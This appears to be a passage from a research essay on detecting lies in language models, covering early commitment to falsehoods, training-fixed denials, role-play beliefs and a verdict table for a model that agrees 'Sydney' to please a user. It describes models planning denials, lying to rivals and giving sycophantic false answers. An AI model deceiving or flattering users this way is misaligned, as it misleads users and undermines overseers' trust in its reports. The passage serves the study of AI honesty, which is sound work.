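A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so it might use the truth to settle on a lie early and then repeat the lie without using the truth again. Similarly, someone who decides in the morning what to tell the police may recite the story that evening without thinking about what really happened. A researcher who changed the model's correct information only at the final answer would see no effect and wrongly conclude that the answer was an honest error.

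One of Shkolnikov's experiments shows how strongly models follow what is already in the text. When a sampled choice among ten options became part of the conversation, the models' later preference matched it in about 99% of cases. This tendency also affected the trading scenario when the models reasoned in writing before answering. About 87% of these passages already stated the eventual answer, so the final scores partly measured whether the model agreed with what it had just written. Shkolnikov therefore cut off each passage before the first sentence that committed to an answer.

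The toy model needs one more term to represent an early lie. Let *c* be the commitment in the earlier text, positive for Canberra and negative for Sydney, and let

*m* = *w* · *t* + *c*, where *c* = *v* · *t*₀

Here *t*₀ is the truth signal when the model writes the commitment, and *t* is the signal when it gives the final answer. Suppose *v* = −1, *w* = 0 and both signals are +1. The margin is −1. Reversing *t* changes nothing, because the final step doesn't use it. Reversing *t*₀ before the model writes the commitment changes *c* to +1, and the model answers "Canberra".

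The objection is therefore correct, but it affects where to intervene more than how to define a lie. The researcher should find the first passage that commits to the false answer, change the information before that passage, and have the model regenerate everything after the change. For the Gender Secret model described by Cooney and colleagues, this means intervening before the reasoning in which the model plans its denial.

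In experiments with one-word answers, the decision to lie can't be made earlier in the reply, but it could still be made within the prompt. In Huan and colleagues' experiments, the lie depended partly on computation at the markers before the reply, so changing only the last position may be too late.

We also can't assume that the model made an earlier decision. In another version of Shkolnikov's game, the models were told to choose an option secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later, they gave answers spread across all ten options. Every run had the same text up to that question, and therefore the same internal state, so the runs could not have held different secret choices. Similarly, a model that says it had planned to lie may be describing a plan that never existed.

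### False answers fixed by training

Training can also lead a model to repeat a falsehood without using the information that originally produced it. Suppose developers reward a model for denying a fact. At first, the model may use the fact to work out what to deny. After enough training, it may give the denial automatically. Calling that denial an honest error seems to overlook how training produced it.

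The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case in its discussion of self-deception. An official destroys the records of her illegal activities and plants false ones, knowing that she will probably forget having done so. A year later, she reads the false records and sincerely believes that she was not involved. If she then denies involvement, she isn't lying, but her denial results from her earlier deception.

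The trained model's answer is likewise not a lie if nothing in that run uses the truth. The developers may still be deceiving the model's users. People can lie to others through something that isn't a person, for example by typing false answers into a cash machine, and training a model to deny a fact could be another way to do this.

New facts can help show whether a denial has become automatic. A model that has only memorised certain false answers shouldn't reliably give false answers about facts that weren't in its training, but a model that still uses the true answer may. By this standard, Jayabahu's Gemma model still used the true answer when it lied to rivals, while the Llama and Mistral models that gave every rival the same answer are closer to the automatic case. A researcher could also use saved copies of a model from different stages of training to test whether an answer that no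 longer depends on the truth once did.

### Models playing a role

A model that plays Aristotle may say that the Sun orbits the Earth. If the model takes on Aristotle's belief while playing him, the answer is sincere. If it represents the claim as false and says it only because Aristotle would, it resembles an actor. The model is not obviously lying in either case, even if a probe trained on ordinary statements classifies the claim as false.

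Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tried to distinguish these possibilities in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B. They used 15 characters, ten of them historical figures and the rest typical people of a period. For each one, they collected 120 false claims that the character would probably have believed. For Darwin, one of these was that light waves travel through an invisible substance called the aether. They also wrote false claims that the character would have rejected, on similar topics.

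The researchers measured how far each method of creating a character shifted a truth probe's scores, on a scale where the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They then put one of the character's false claims in the model's mouth and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Finally, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama:

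| Method | Shift in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on 300 in-character replies | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training starts with a written description of a character's voice and worldview, then trains the model on self-descriptions in that character. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour caused by narrow training, here on bad medical advice. The last row covers different false claims, such as denials of historical atrocities, so it is only loosely comparable with the others.

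Training on in-character replies made the model adopt the character's identity about 98% of the time, but it usually gave up the character's false beliefs when challenged, often while still speaking as the character. It defended true claims from the character's period 64.9% of the time, so it wasn't giving way to every challenge. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play, including prompted role-play, mostly changes what a model says without changing what it represents as true. Deeper character training changes both to some extent, more clearly in the larger model.

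The probe results don't clearly support this conclusion. After the in-character training, the claims scored 0.43 on average, close to the midpoint between false and true. Training had raised the average by only 0.05, so it must have been about 0.38 before. The model may represent these claims as plausible but doubtful rather than plainly false. The researchers also did not change the truth signal while the model was speaking in character, so the study doesn't show whether the model used that signal to choose its words.

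The results suggest that some false claims a model makes in a role are performances and others may be closer to beliefs, depending on how the model acquired the role. To tell them apart, a researcher can check whether the model keeps the claim after the role ends and whether it uses the claim in new reasoning. It also matters whether the user knows about the role. On the traditional definition, an actor is lying if he delivers a line to make the audience believe he is really dying. If a model agrees about Sydney because it is playing an agreeable assistant, the user hasn't been told that it is performing, so the role alone doesn't excuse the answer.

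### Verdicts for the Sydney example

The table applies these distinctions to a model that says "Sydney" to an insistent user. It assumes that the probe works under pressure and that the interventions also cover earlier positions where the model could have settled the answer.

| Result | Verdict it supports | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The scores favour "Canberra", but sampling produces "Sydney" | An accident of sampling | Whether earlier sampled text had already affected the scores |
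| The model gives the wrong capital even without pressure, and no probe finds the correct one | Honest error from absent information | Whether another wording or a better probe would recover it |
| The model answers "Canberra" without pressure, but the correct information doesn't form under pressure | Error from pre-empted information, possibly motivated | Whether training to please users causes the failure, and whether that counts as a motive |
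| Changing the correct information affects neither the answer's scores nor any other behaviour tested | Error despite unread information | Whether other components compensate, other copies exist or untested behaviour depends on it |
| Changing the correct information affects a flight booking but not the answer | Divided access to information, and possibly self-deception | Whether the answer is sincere and motivated, or written reasoning shows that the model knew it was false |
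| Removing the correct information makes "Sydney" more likely | Bias, habit, conformity or a white lie | Whether the information works as a belief, and whether the model is trying to mislead the user about the capital or about its own view |
| Reversing the correct information changes the answer to "Canberra" | A candidate for a lie | Whether the model understood the answer, was making an assertion and had marked Canberra as correct before the intervention |
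| The same reversal works, and the preference for "Sydney" weakens when the answer can't mislead the user | A lie on both definitions, if the information is a belief and the answer an assertion | Whether the effect survives changes in wording, and whether the aim came from the prompt, from training or from a role |
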